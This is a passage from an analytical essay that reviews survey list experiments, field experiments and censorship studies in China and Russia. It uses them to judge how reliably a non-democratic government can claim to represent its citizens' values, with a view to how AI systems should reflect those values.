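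Beltoft and colleagues also used a simulation to test how easily hostile participants could spoil the process. In it, many artificial citizens propose changes and a committee decides. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that good-faith members held 75 percent of the committee's seats. This is encouraging for Denmark, although simulated citizens are much simpler than real ones. The seat requirement matters more in a country where the government appoints the committee, because the hostile participants could include the officials running it.

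Beltoft and colleagues admit that someone must design the procedure before anyone has authorized it. Whelan made the same point about deciding who belongs to a people. Beltoft and colleagues also borrow from Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of public participation by how much power citizens get. Near the bottom, officials stage participation to win approval for what they have already decided. Higher up, they listen but don't have to act on what they hear, and at the top citizens share control. China's consultation on the clothing clause belongs in the middle, since lawmakers gave way but could have refused.

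An unelected government could copy the Danish procedure, so outsiders would have to check more than whether it followed the steps. They could start with the record of contested provisions. If a constitution for 1.4 billion people listed disagreements about food and funerals but none about religion or one-party rule, the most likely explanation would be that people had been afraid to propose provisions on those subjects.

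## Surveys of citizens under non-democratic rule

A government that has not won a free vote can still cite opinion polls, and China's does very well in them. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) reports that 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents in the 2018 World Values Survey had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center found that 93 percent of Chinese people were satisfied with the central government in 2016, a result Chinese state media often cite. Respondents do express less trust in some parts of the state. In the 2015 Asian Barometer, another large survey, 86.7 percent trusted the national government but only 63.7 percent trusted their local one.

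These figures come from direct questions, often asked by a stranger at the door or through a link on a phone. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters*, points out that respondents seldom know who is asking or who will see their answers. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents cannot be sure that they are safe. Some may also treat the survey as a test. Chinese schools examine pupils on Party ideology, and the economist Yasheng Huang has compared asking citizens to rate their leaders to giving them "a single-choice exam".

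### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran argued that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because many people had hidden their discontent by publicly stating views they did not hold, which he called preference falsification. Once some people showed their discontent, others found it safer to do the same.

Surveys record what people are willing to state, and falsification can distort the results in more than one way. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary society of ten people whom a pollster asks about their confidence in the government. Three give a warmer answer than they believe. Two who dislike the government censor themselves by replying "don't know", which withholds their view without stating a false one. Another replies "don't know" because she has no opinion. The pollster sees only the answers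 and cannot tell which are sincere.

Citizens who falsify their views mislead their rulers as well as pollsters. In *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, Pan and Xu (2025) argue that strong pressure to conform probably keeps rulers from getting reliable information about what their society thinks. A government that frightens its citizens into agreeing may therefore misdescribe their values without realizing it.

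### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them having to reveal it. It usually works like this:

1. The researchers write three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football", "I would like to live by the sea" and "I eat breakfast every day".
2. They divide the respondents into two groups at random.
3. The control group sees the three statements. The treatment group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government".
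4. Everyone reports how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average.

Suppose that 2,000 people take part, 1,000 in each group, and give these made-up answers:

| Number of statements agreed with | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 people | 40 people |
| 1 | 450 | 240 |
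| 2 | 400 | 380 |
| 3 | 50 | 310 |
| 4 | not possible | 30 |
| **Average** | **1.40** | **2.05** |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the treatment group would also have averaged about 1.40 on the three harmless statements. The extra 0.65 must come from the fourth. Each person who supports the government adds one to the total, so an extra 0.65 per person means about 65 percent support it. If 90 percent of the same people say yes when asked directly, the 25-point gap is the estimate of preference falsification.

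In this example, the margin of error is about 7 points either way on the list estimate and a little over 1 point on the direct question. The researchers would need roughly 30 times as many respondents to make the list estimate as precise as the direct one. A gap of 4 or 5 points between the two estimates could easily be chance.

The protection is also incomplete, because a person in the treatment group who agrees with none of the statements reveals that he does not support the government. If he is afraid, he may answer "one" instead, which makes the government look more popular than it is. Researchers try to choose the harmless statements so that few people would reject all of them or accept all of them.

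### What researchers have found in China

The political scientist Wenfang Tang found the smallest gap, in a list experiment he added to the World Values Survey's face-to-face interviews in China in 2012 and 2013. The list experiment put trust in the central government at 88 percent, compared with 92 percent when people were asked directly. Critics have objected that some of the harmless statements on his list concerned habits that others could check, such as going to a sports match every week. Interviewers have also seen respondents count list items on their fingers, which reveals their answers.

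Online surveys have produced much larger gaps. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments on standard measures of support for the Chinese government and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. The published version put the gap at about 25 points. Li, Shi and Zhu, also using an online survey, found a gap of 28 points.

Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, shortly after China removed the two-term limit on its presidency. They asked a control group how many of four kinds of people they trusted (neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police). Other groups got the same list plus either the central or the local government. Trust in the central government was 76.7 percent by list and 90.4 percent by direct question, and trust in local government was 67 and 72.3 percent. Support for ending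 the term limit was 59.6 percent by direct question and about 37 percent in a separate list experiment. The margin of error on the list estimate is too wide to show that a majority opposed the change, but the estimate gives no evidence that a majority supported it.

Truex also cites a list experiment by the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, published in 2024. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping, 91 percent agreed that the government worked for the people and 86 percent said China's system of government was best. When estimated from the list experiment, the figures were 65 to 70 percent for Xi, about 65 percent for the government and just over 50 percent for the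 system.

Of the people who said directly that they would not protest against the government, only 8 percent gave fear as the reason, and nearly all the others said they supported its policies. In a list experiment, which conceals individual answers, nearly 40 percent of respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting. If that estimate is right, the scarcity of street protest in China is weak evidence of consent.

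*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) is the first published large list experiment since Tang's to use a national sample interviewed in person. The interviews took place in 2015 with 12,156 people. The harmless items were doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and the sensitive item was county or district officials. The list experiment found that an estimated 23.4 percent trusted these officials, plus or minus 5 points. In a different national survey a year earlier, 37.8 percent said they trusted them when asked directly.

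The gap is less certain than the size of the sample suggests, because the two surveys asked the question differently. In the direct survey, people rated their trust from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as trust. But both figures are far below the 67 percent that Nicholson and Huang found for local government. The wording may explain part of the difference, since people can trust the county government as an institution and still distrust the officials who run it. Online respondents also tend to be younger and better educated than the population.

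### What researchers have found in Russia

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used lists of politicians to estimate support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. In January, respondents shown three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and those also shown Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies 81 percent support for Putin, compared with 86 percent when people were asked directly. Over two rounds and two kinds of list, the estimate was about 80 percent, compared with about 87 percent when asked directly, and the researchers found little evidence that people were lying.

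The same team repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022 and found much larger gaps. In 2020 and 2021, 63 to 69 percent of respondents said they supported Putin when asked directly, but list experiments put his support at only 40 to 54 percent (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*). In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the figures were 84 and 63 percent.

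This may not reflect growing fear, because approval also fell on the researchers' placebo lists, in which the added name was someone Russians could safely like or dislike. In March 2021, 56 percent said directly that they approved of Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, but only 34 percent did so by list. For the late Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 61 and 39 percent. Fear probably doesn't explain why a fifth of Russians would pretend to approve of Castro. More likely, people undercount when a list gets longer, which the researchers call artificial deflation. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though they could not be sure. The independent Levada Center still recorded approval of Putin at 85 to 87 percent in 2024, according to the exiled outlet IStories (2024).

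| Study | Interviews | What respondents supported or trusted | Direct | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | In person, 2012–13 | China's central government | 92% | 88% |
| Li and colleagues | In person, 2014 (direct) and 2015 (list) | Chinese county or district officials | 37.8% | 23.4% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | China's central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | about 37% |
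| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, June 2020 | Xi Jinping | 94% | 65–70% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, June 2020 | China's system of government | 86% | just over 50% |
| Frye and colleagues | In person, January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% |
| Frye and colleagues | In person, June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55–63% |

### How far to trust the estimates

Across 21 studies of authoritarian regimes, direct questions overstated support by an average of 14.2 points, according to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects a widely used review of list experiments. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one country. The review's estimates imply that a new study would have only a 50% chance of finding a gap between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

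Some of this variation comes from chance. Frye and colleagues interviewed about 1,600 people in each round, so each list estimate had a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The dates also matter, since Tang's interviews took place as Xi was coming to power and before he tightened controls on speech. The setting may affect answers too, because respondents may fear a website that the police could be watching more than an interviewer in person, or the reverse.

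Carter, Carter and Schick regard their list figures as an upper bound on support for the Chinese government, because respondents who fear online surveillance may give a safe answer even to a list. The researchers also found more support on the question that named Xi than on the milder question about the system, where people had less to fear from disagreeing. This pattern could reflect fear, but direct answers also showed more support for Xi (94 percent) than for the system (86 percent), so some people may simply like Xi more.

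The Russian placebo lists give reason to doubt that list estimates are always an upper bound, because undercounting can make them too low. Careless answers can also make them too low. A respondent who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, a difference of 0.5, so random answers pull the estimate toward 50 percent. If true support were 90 percent and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the list would give 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 percent.

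Careless answers alone cannot explain the Chinese results. About 60 percent of respondents would have had to answer at random to bring support for Xi down from 94 percent to 67, and the researchers had already removed the fastest and slowest respondents. Undercounting is harder to rule out, because the gaps for Castro and Brezhnev in Russia in 2021 were almost as large as the gap for Xi. But those surveys took place in person, and a similar experiment on Putin among online respondents overstated his support. Without placebo lists in the Chinese survey, researchers cannot tell how much of the gap is due to fear.

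Other evidence suggests that much of the approval is real. Shen and Truex cite an experiment in which Chinese respondents gave no more politically correct answers after hearing that the Communist Party was connected to the survey. But people already assume that the Party can see any survey, which weakens this evidence. Nicholson and Huang argue that their respondents' lack of enthusiasm for ending the term limit makes their trust in the government more believable, since people who indirectly criticize one decision are probably not inventing all their praise.

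*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, tried to avoid relying on stated opinions by measuring how readily Chinese participants associated the government with good or bad words. It found a positive association that was unrelated to the trust participants reported. Skeptics reply that this association could come from years of propaganda or from a habit of caution.

A majority of Chinese citizens probably supported the central government when researchers ran these experiments, though probably far fewer than 90 percent did. Even the lowest estimate of Chinese support for the national system is about half. Truex reaches a similar judgment and doubts that any leader has an approval rating of 95 percent. The best-known estimates are at least six years old and predate the collapse of China's property boom and the 2022 protests against its Covid lockdowns.

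### People who do not answer

Some people skip a question to avoid either lying or telling the truth. Shen and Truex used such non-answers to build an index of self-censorship from World Values Survey data covering many countries. The index is the share of people who skipped three political questions, on democracy, human rights and confidence in the government, minus the share who skipped three harmless ones, on television, trust in other people and satisfaction with life. If 12 percent skipped the political questions and 2 percent the harmless ones, the index would be 10 points.

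The index averaged 2.2 points in authoritarian countries, only slightly higher than the 1.4 points in full democracies. In Singapore, Thailand, Kuwait and Zimbabwe, people skipped political questions about as often as people in democracies did. China had some of the highest scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012. Truex estimates that about a tenth of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime in surveys. Authoritarian countries that elected their rulers scored 2 to 4 points lower than other authoritarian countries, which fits the idea that even a skewed election gets people used to hearing opposition.

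A low score does not prove that people are honest, because someone who knows the expected answer can give it instead of saying "don't know". The harshest governments also keep pollsters out, so the index has no score for North Korea. A list experiment cannot reveal the views of people who refuse the whole interview. When Frye and colleagues surveyed Russians in June 2022, only 43 percent of the people approached agreed to take part.

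In China, women, older people, rural residents, people outside the Communist Party and people with less education skip political questions most often. Some of them may not know what a term such as "human rights" means. Subtracting the rate at which people skip harmless questions only partly corrects for this, because rating one's own life is easier than rating one's country's democracy. Li and colleagues compared earlier studies and found that better-off Chinese are less likely to skip a sensitive question but more likely to answer it falsely. Dropping blank answers therefore excludes many poor and rural people and leaves a sample that is more likely to answer falsely.

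Newer methods use the whole pattern of a person's answers. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, observe that researchers usually decide for themselves which questions are sensitive, and propose grouping respondents by how they answer so that the data can help identify those questions.

### Approval of a government and agreement with its values

Approval ratings do not measure whether citizens share their government's values, even when people answer honestly. People may approve of a government because incomes are rising, because it is fighting a war or because they fear what would replace it. In Russia, the share of people who said they approved of Putin when asked directly rose from 63 percent in November 2020 to 84 percent in June 2022. A fifth of Russians are unlikely to have changed their values in nineteen months. Congruence is the political science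 term for how closely a government's positions match those of its citizens. Measuring it requires asking citizens about the positions themselves.

Approval may not show that people feel well served. When asked directly, Chinese people who receive state health insurance or pensions report more trust in local officials than non-recipients do. Li and colleagues found that this link disappeared in their list experiment, a method that hides each person's answer. Some beneficiaries may have felt they owed the government a grateful answer.

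Chinese citizens disagree with one another and with the Party on particular issues. Pan and Xu surveyed three groups of Chinese respondents, two of urban adults recruited online and one of first-year university students in China and the United States. The questions covered political freedom, markets, nationalism, traditional customs, social equality and the treatment of ethnic minorities. People who favored more political freedom also tended to favor freer markets, with a correlation of about 0.5, and to be less nationalistic. Views on equality and minorities were mostly separate from the rest, so people's answers did not fall on a single scale from loyal to dissident.

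These views also lasted. When Pan and Xu questioned urban adults again after a month, the correlation between old and new answers was about 0.75 on political freedom, markets, nationalism and tradition. Among the students it was still 0.59 to 0.67 after a year that included the start of the Covid pandemic. Researchers find similar stability in the United States, though over longer periods. People who guessed the official answer could also be consistent, but then far more of them would have given that answer.

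CSIS's *Public Opinion in China*, a summary by a Washington research institute of earlier surveys by Pan and Xu, gives examples:

- **Speech:** almost 60 percent of respondents in 2018 and 2019 supported letting people express their views on government policy, whether positive or negative.
- **Family:** most thought the government should not interfere in whether people have children or how many. China had limited most families to one child until 2015.
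- **Land:** about a third wanted individuals to be able to own and sell land, which Chinese law does not allow, and a slim majority were opposed.
- **Nationalism:** most supported barring foreign journalists who regularly criticize China, and most opposed dual citizenship. But most also wanted the government to avoid military conflict where possible.

The government could truthfully claim that its citizens agree with it on dual citizenship, but not on criticism of its policies. The figures describe urban internet users, so they cannot show that the whole country has a liberal majority.

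Wealthier and better-educated respondents held more liberal views in these surveys. That seems to conflict with a list experiment by Carter, Carter and Schick, which found that college graduates supported the Party more than early school leavers did. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, but a graduate can also support Xi's government, which has served her well, and still want freer speech. If she does, a developer can infer very little from her approval of the government about how she would want a chatbot to discuss censorship.

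Opposition to the government can be just as poor a guide to values. Truex describes interviews and an online survey by Jee and Zhang. About 42 percent of respondents opposed the present system, but about half of these opponents also rejected multiparty democracy. Many of them worried about losing good positions that depended on the state. The Party's claim that Chinese people do not want Western democracy may therefore be true of some of its critics.

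Chinese citizens also disagree about foreign policy. Chinese officials call unification with Taiwan the shared aspiration of all Chinese people. In a survey by Liu and Li that Truex cites, 55 percent of respondents found unification by force acceptable, and the same share found keeping the present situation acceptable. About half accepted both warlike and peaceful options. According to China Focus' *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, most of the 2,506 people in a survey that ended in January 2026 supported closer economic cooperation with Russia but opposed sending Chinese troops to help it.

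### Questions that pollsters leave out

The Chinese government influences which questions pollsters ask its citizens. It requires official approval for social surveys that Chinese organizations carry out for foreigners. Truex recalls that the large face-to-face surveys of the 2000s, often run jointly by Chinese and Western universities, needed substantial government agreement to their questionnaires. Such collaboration has since become harder.

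Researchers also choose to leave out some questions. Pan and Xu avoided politically sensitive topics and current events, partly because people are more likely to give false answers about them. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it omits the subjects on which a government's claims about its people most need checking. Researchers can ask whether markets should set prices or whether children should obey their parents much more safely than they can ask whether the Communist Party should have to compete for power, or what people think of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

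Online surveys in China have asked more sensitive questions, such as those about term limits and protest, but their samples are weaker. Both kinds of survey miss some citizens. Truex has never seen a project that adequately sampled Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting cannot make up for people whom nobody interviewed. In the experiments by Carter, Carter and Schick, minorities were more likely than Han Chinese to express support for Xi when asked directly, but about 20 percentage points less likely when asked using a list. If fear explains this reversal, direct polls are least reliable for minorities, whose values the government is also most likely to misstate.

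## Experiments on official responsiveness and on citizens' access to information

Surveys record what citizens say, but they do not show whether officials act on it or whether citizens would keep their views if they knew more. A non-democratic government that claims to speak for its people may well assert that its officials do act on citizens' views and that those views would survive better information. Researchers have tested these claims, mostly in China, where officials run public complaint channels and censors block much foreign news.

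### What makes county officials answer

Most of China's 2,869 counties and urban districts run a web forum where residents can write to officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent a request to 2,103 of these forums from a fictional man. He and his wife had both lost their jobs, and he was supporting a sick mother and a son at school. He had applied for Dibao, the national minimum-income payment, but his neighborhood committee had told him he was not eligible, so he asked the county for help.

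The researchers randomly divided the counties into four groups. One group received only this request, and the other three received it with a sentence or two added. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

| What the writer added | Counties | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read | Reply with the information he needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | 21% | 18% |
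| Others here have the same problem, and we may do something together | 525 | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| I will have to report this to higher officials | 531 | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| I am a long-standing Party member who has always followed its leadership | 528 | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Hinting at collective action and threatening to complain to superiors each raised the reply rate by a statistically significant amount, but claiming loyalty to the Party did not. The hint at collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design expected it to have no effect. The hint also made officials more likely to reply in public. Chen and colleagues suggest that one public answer reaches everyone who shares a grievance, whereas an official who fears a complaint to superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

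About a third of counties answered a polite request from a stranger, so these governments do respond to some citizens. But a reply is not in itself a benefit, and some replies only told the man that he had left out his address. The experiment also can't show why officials answered the polite request. The cause of the extra replies to the other versions is clearer, because the man's need was the same in every version and only the risk to the officials changed. Chen and colleagues write that an official might fear unrest because it can harm his career, take up his time or disrupt his opportunities for corruption. Any of these concerns could lead him to help people without sharing their values.

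The forums also inform officials, since staff regularly send summaries of the complaints, often weekly, to the county's chief executive and Party secretary. A county government that says its residents struggle with medical costs may therefore have good evidence for the claim. It is less likely to learn that they dislike the Party, because about 80 percent of the forums require a name, 60 percent require a phone number, and fewer than 5 percent publish posts without review.

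Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou ran similar tests on mayors' offices, one level above the counties. Their *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017) found that the offices answered about as often as elected officials had in comparable studies of democracies. The offices treated questions about Dibao much like questions about taxes, private business and unemployment benefits, so the county results probably apply beyond welfare. In an earlier test, however, they found that officials were about a third less likely to help people with Muslim-sounding names. Elected politicians discriminate too, and researchers found that US state legislators answered fewer emails signed with a typically Black name. A minority that gets fewer answers has less reason to write, so its concerns may be missing from the summaries that officials read.

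### Representation within bounds

Deputies to China's National People's Congress also respond selectively to citizens' concerns. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Truex compared their proposals with the policy preferences citizens reported in surveys. Deputies reflected their constituents' concerns on subjects such as health care and schooling but avoided political reform. Truex calls this "representation within bounds". The deputies inform the Party of grievances without encouraging demands it does not intend to meet.

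Deputies have good reasons to accept the bounds. The Party controls their selection, and the seats are valuable. In an earlier study, Truex estimated that a company whose chief executive joined the congress earned an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year in stock returns.

A field experiment in Vietnam, another one-party state, gives stronger evidence that legislators can respond to citizens' opinions on policy. Before a debate on an education law, Jason Todd, Edmund Malesky and colleagues told randomly chosen members of the National Assembly what their constituents thought of it. These members took a more active part in the debate than colleagues who were not told. The Vietnamese Communist Party allows differences of opinion on education law, so the experiment fits within Truex's bounds.

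### What censors remove

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested whether China's censors try to hide discontent by deleting criticism. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after they appeared, and later found that censors had removed about 13 percent of them. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to be removed than praise. Censors removed posts about events that could bring people onto the streets much more often, even when the posts supported the government.

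That comparison leaves open whether the posts differed in some other way. In 2014 the same researchers therefore wrote about 1,200 posts, submitted them to 100 sites at random and tracked which ones disappeared. Posts about real protests and similar events were again more likely to disappear than posts on other subjects, whether they favored the government or opposed it.

Other researchers dispute how much criticism the censors tolerated. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky pointed out in 2019 that some of the critical posts in the 2013 study answered official requests for comments on draft policies. Because officials had invited those posts, their survival doesn't show much about how censors treated uninvited criticism. The evidence also dates from 2011 to 2013, before Xi Jinping's government tightened its control of the internet. The finding that censors strongly target collective action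 has held up better than the claim that they allow criticism.

### Testing the pattern

Together these studies suggest that China's government responds to citizens on services and local grievances but not on who rules. Experiments support only the first part of that claim. Nobody has sent randomly chosen counties a request for competitive elections, and doing so could put people in danger. Chen and colleagues asked about a welfare payment partly because such questions are common and would not arouse suspicion. The evidence that the government does not respond on who rules comes from what deputies leave out and from what happens to people who ask. Liu Xiaobo, who helped write a 2008 manifesto calling for elections and an end to one-party rule, was sentenced in 2009 to eleven years in prison.

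Some local cases don't fit a simple division by subject. In 2018 workers at Jasic, a welding-equipment company in Shenzhen, tried to form a union over pay and conditions. Their grievances were local and their student supporters called themselves Marxists, but police detained both workers and students. The request for Dibao had drawn more replies when it hinted that neighbors might act together, whereas the Jasic workers had actually organized. Officials seem to respond to grievances partly to stop people from organizing around them.

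In 2011, villagers in Wukan, in southern China, protested over land sales and drove out their officials, and in 2012 the provincial government let them elect new ones. Many observers took this as a sign that local government might open up. In 2016, after the villagers prepared to protest again, a court sentenced the village chief they had elected to more than three years in prison for bribery, and riot police took control of the village.

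National policy can change as well. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks and detained some of the protesters. The protests may have hastened the change, but it is hard to say by how much, because the virus was already spreading beyond control and the lockdowns were expensive.

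The pattern therefore holds fairly well if it includes organization as well as subject, so a government's account of its citizens' wishes deserves more trust on some subjects than on others. Chinese officials have several ways to learn what people want from hospitals, and good reasons to find out. They have almost no way to learn whether people want competing parties, because they punish those who say so. Even on hospitals, a complaint shows that someone needs treatment but not how he thinks a doctor should weigh a patient's wishes against the family's, the kind of question people may ask an AI model.

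### Przeworski's objection

So far, officials have mostly seemed to be trying to avoid trouble. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who lived under communist rule in Poland, thinks his colleagues rely too much on this kind of explanation. His *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) criticizes mathematical models in which a ruler tries to stay in power through some mix of repression, censorship and propaganda. Many of these models take conditions in the country as given. The ruler does nothing when times are good, and when they are bad he hides the news, then explains it away, and finally uses force, without ever trying to improve conditions.

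Przeworski replies that autocracies "collect garbage, regulate traffic, issue dog licenses, and fill street holes". By his figures, average Chinese incomes have risen sixfold since 1978, and former peasants who now live in decent city apartments do not need propaganda to know that their lives have improved. He also withdraws his earlier statement that dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections, since some must have been popular for a time. Models of mass protest may also exaggerate its importance, because only about one in eight authoritarian breakdowns comes through protest from below.

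This useful correction fits the survey evidence that most Chinese citizens probably supported the central government. It also offers another explanation for why some counties answered a polite letter. Officials may sometimes help people because it is their job. But governments deserve only a limited kind of credit for this. Nearly everyone wants a higher income and safe streets, so a ruler can provide them without knowing how citizens differ over religion, family or free speech.

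Przeworski also does not treat silence as a sign of consent where people cannot safely object. He is equally doubtful about claims that people would think differently if they heard more than one side, because in his view nobody can verify a claim about something that has not happened. That goes too far, because an experiment can estimate the average effect on a group by letting some people hear the other side and comparing them with similar people who do not. It cannot show what any one person would have thought.

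### Giving students uncensored news

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran such an experiment in Beijing. Their 2018 working paper describes the procedure in detail:

1. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, most of them at one of the country's most selective. They set aside 331 who already used tools to reach blocked websites.
2. They gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free subscription to such a tool for 18 months.
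3. They also encouraged a random two-thirds to read foreign news. For two months these students received newsletters about foreign news sites. For the next two they could take four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for correct answers that were easy to find on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times*.
4. They surveyed everyone again after 6 and 18 months. At the end, 1,372 students answered.

Access alone changed very little. Of the students who received the tool without encouragement, 53 percent activated it, and fewer than 5 percent of its active users regularly read foreign news. The newsletters had little effect on reading either. The quizzes raised the time spent on *The New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Students kept reading for the remaining year after the payments stopped, and they read more in weeks when the paper carried more stories that Chinese media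 left out. At the end, 23 percent of the students who received both the tool and the encouragement paid to keep the tool.

Low demand for banned information is poor evidence of what people would want if they had tried it, though a government could cite it as proof that its citizens do not want foreign news. The students in Chen and Yang's study showed little interest at the start, when they expected foreign news to tell them little that they did not already know. Those who read it revised that opinion. Chen and Yang conclude that the blocks had left students unable to judge what they were missing.

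Students who received both the tool and the encouragement also changed their views of China. The table's comparison group combines students without the tool and students who received it without encouragement.

| Final survey, April 2017 | Comparison group | Tool and encouragement | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 6.8% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Forecast of the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017 | 3,364 | 3,046 | 3,307 |
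| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | about 7.4 | about 5.8 | – |
| Planned to apply to a graduate school abroad | 21% | 35% | – |

Students with the tool and the encouragement also knew more about events that Chinese media had not reported, were more likely to say that the political system needed fundamental change, and placed more importance on living in a democracy. They rated the government's economic and political performance more than a point lower out of ten. Their satisfaction with its diplomacy did not change, and they were no more likely to have joined a protest. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, gives the increase in plans to study abroad as 64 percent, the same change as the 14 points in the table.

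The fall in trust is large, but the average stayed above the middle of the scale. That average covers all the students in the group, only 47 percent of whom became regular readers. If these readers account for the whole change, their trust fell by more than 3 points, to about 4.

Knowing more did not always make the students' forecasts more accurate. Chen and Yang offered them money for guesses close to the published figures, and the comparison group did better on both growth and the stock index. Some economists distrust China's growth figures, so a pessimist might have been right about the economy and still missed the published number. That explanation doesn't work for the stock index, because nobody disputes its closing level. Students who read *The New York Times* learned facts that censors had hidden, but they may also have been influenced by its journalists' choice of subjects. Chen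 and Yang note that becoming more like people who already read foreign news is not the same as getting closer to the truth.

Foreign news does not always lower Chinese readers' opinions of China, either. Chen and Yang cite work by Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh in which reading selected foreign articles about other countries sometimes improved Chinese readers' opinions of China, at least briefly. Perhaps those readers had thought life abroad was better than it was.

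### New textbooks and new attitudes

The Chinese government has also changed what people know, on a much larger scale. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new high school textbooks, including ones for the compulsory politics course, with the stated aim of shaping students' outlook. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen et al., 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University to see whether the textbooks had done so.

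Provinces adopted the new books in different years, and only for students entering high school. In a province that switched in 2008, students who had started a year earlier kept the old books until they finished. Cantoni and colleagues compared such neighboring year groups. To allow for differences between year groups that had nothing to do with the books, they compared the change in a switching province with the change in provinces where every year group had used the same books. Students from Shandong, which switched in 2004, had all used the new books, and those from Sichuan, which switched in 2010, had all used the old ones, so any differences between year groups there must have had other causes.

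Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were warier of free markets and unrestrained democracy. The government had intended all of these changes. The books did not significantly affect students' sense of national identity. Views on the environment either did not change or moved in the opposite direction from what the government intended, perhaps because students thought that protecting the environment would slow economic growth. Students who had used the new books also invested less in stocks and bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but their political activity was much the same.

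The textbooks' effects seem smaller than those in the internet experiment. Chen and Yang use the persuasion rate, which is the estimated share of people without a given view who adopted it because of what they read. Their median rate was 44.8 percent, which they report is higher than the rate for the textbooks. The two groups' circumstances also differed. Many of the Peking University students had lived away from home, with access to more varied opinions, for a year or more when they answered the survey, and the books still had some effect.

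### How far this stands in for reflection

In the internet experiment, students in Beijing became less supportive of the government when they learned more. This is some of the best evidence, at least for such students, against any claim by a government that its citizens would support it if they knew more. The textbook study found that part of the support had come from the state's own teaching. By Williams's principle that power cannot justify itself through agreement it has produced, that part should not count in the state's favor. Yet the average student in the internet experiment still expressed moderate trust, so these results offer little evidence for outsiders' expectation that support will collapse once censorship ends.

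The experiment is a long way from measuring idealized values. It gave students more information, mainly from one newspaper, for a few minutes a week, but it did not arrange for them to hear the best reply to what they had read or to discuss it with people who disagreed. In Yudkowsky's terms, it extrapolated only a short distance, which makes it easier to check but leaves out much of what he meant by extrapolation.

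The experiment also measured judgments about the government more than values. A student who learns about a corruption scandal may trust officials less while caring about honesty as much as before. The importance students gave to living in a democracy, which is closer to a value, did rise. Nobody asked students whether they had changed their minds about obligations to parents or how a society should treat religion.

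The students were unusually well educated, and only 6 percent belonged to the Communist Party. Chen and Yang found that knowledge increased most among students from poorer, rural and less connected families, who had fewer other ways to reach uncensored news. The effect on ordinary citizens might therefore be larger, or smaller because fewer of them would want to read foreign news.

Some features of the experiment do resemble reflection. The change lasted more than a year after the payments ended, and students who had tried foreign news valued it more than those who had not. This is better evidence than a change that disappears within a week, because the students had time to reconsider. Researchers could do something similar with textbooks by telling former pupils what the government had wanted the books to achieve, showing them the rival accounts and asking their opinions again. Any views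 the pupils still held would more plausibly be their own.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

The officials in these studies had reasons to pay attention to citizens even though voters could not remove them, but those reasons may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could reduce this dependence without any sudden takeover by machines.

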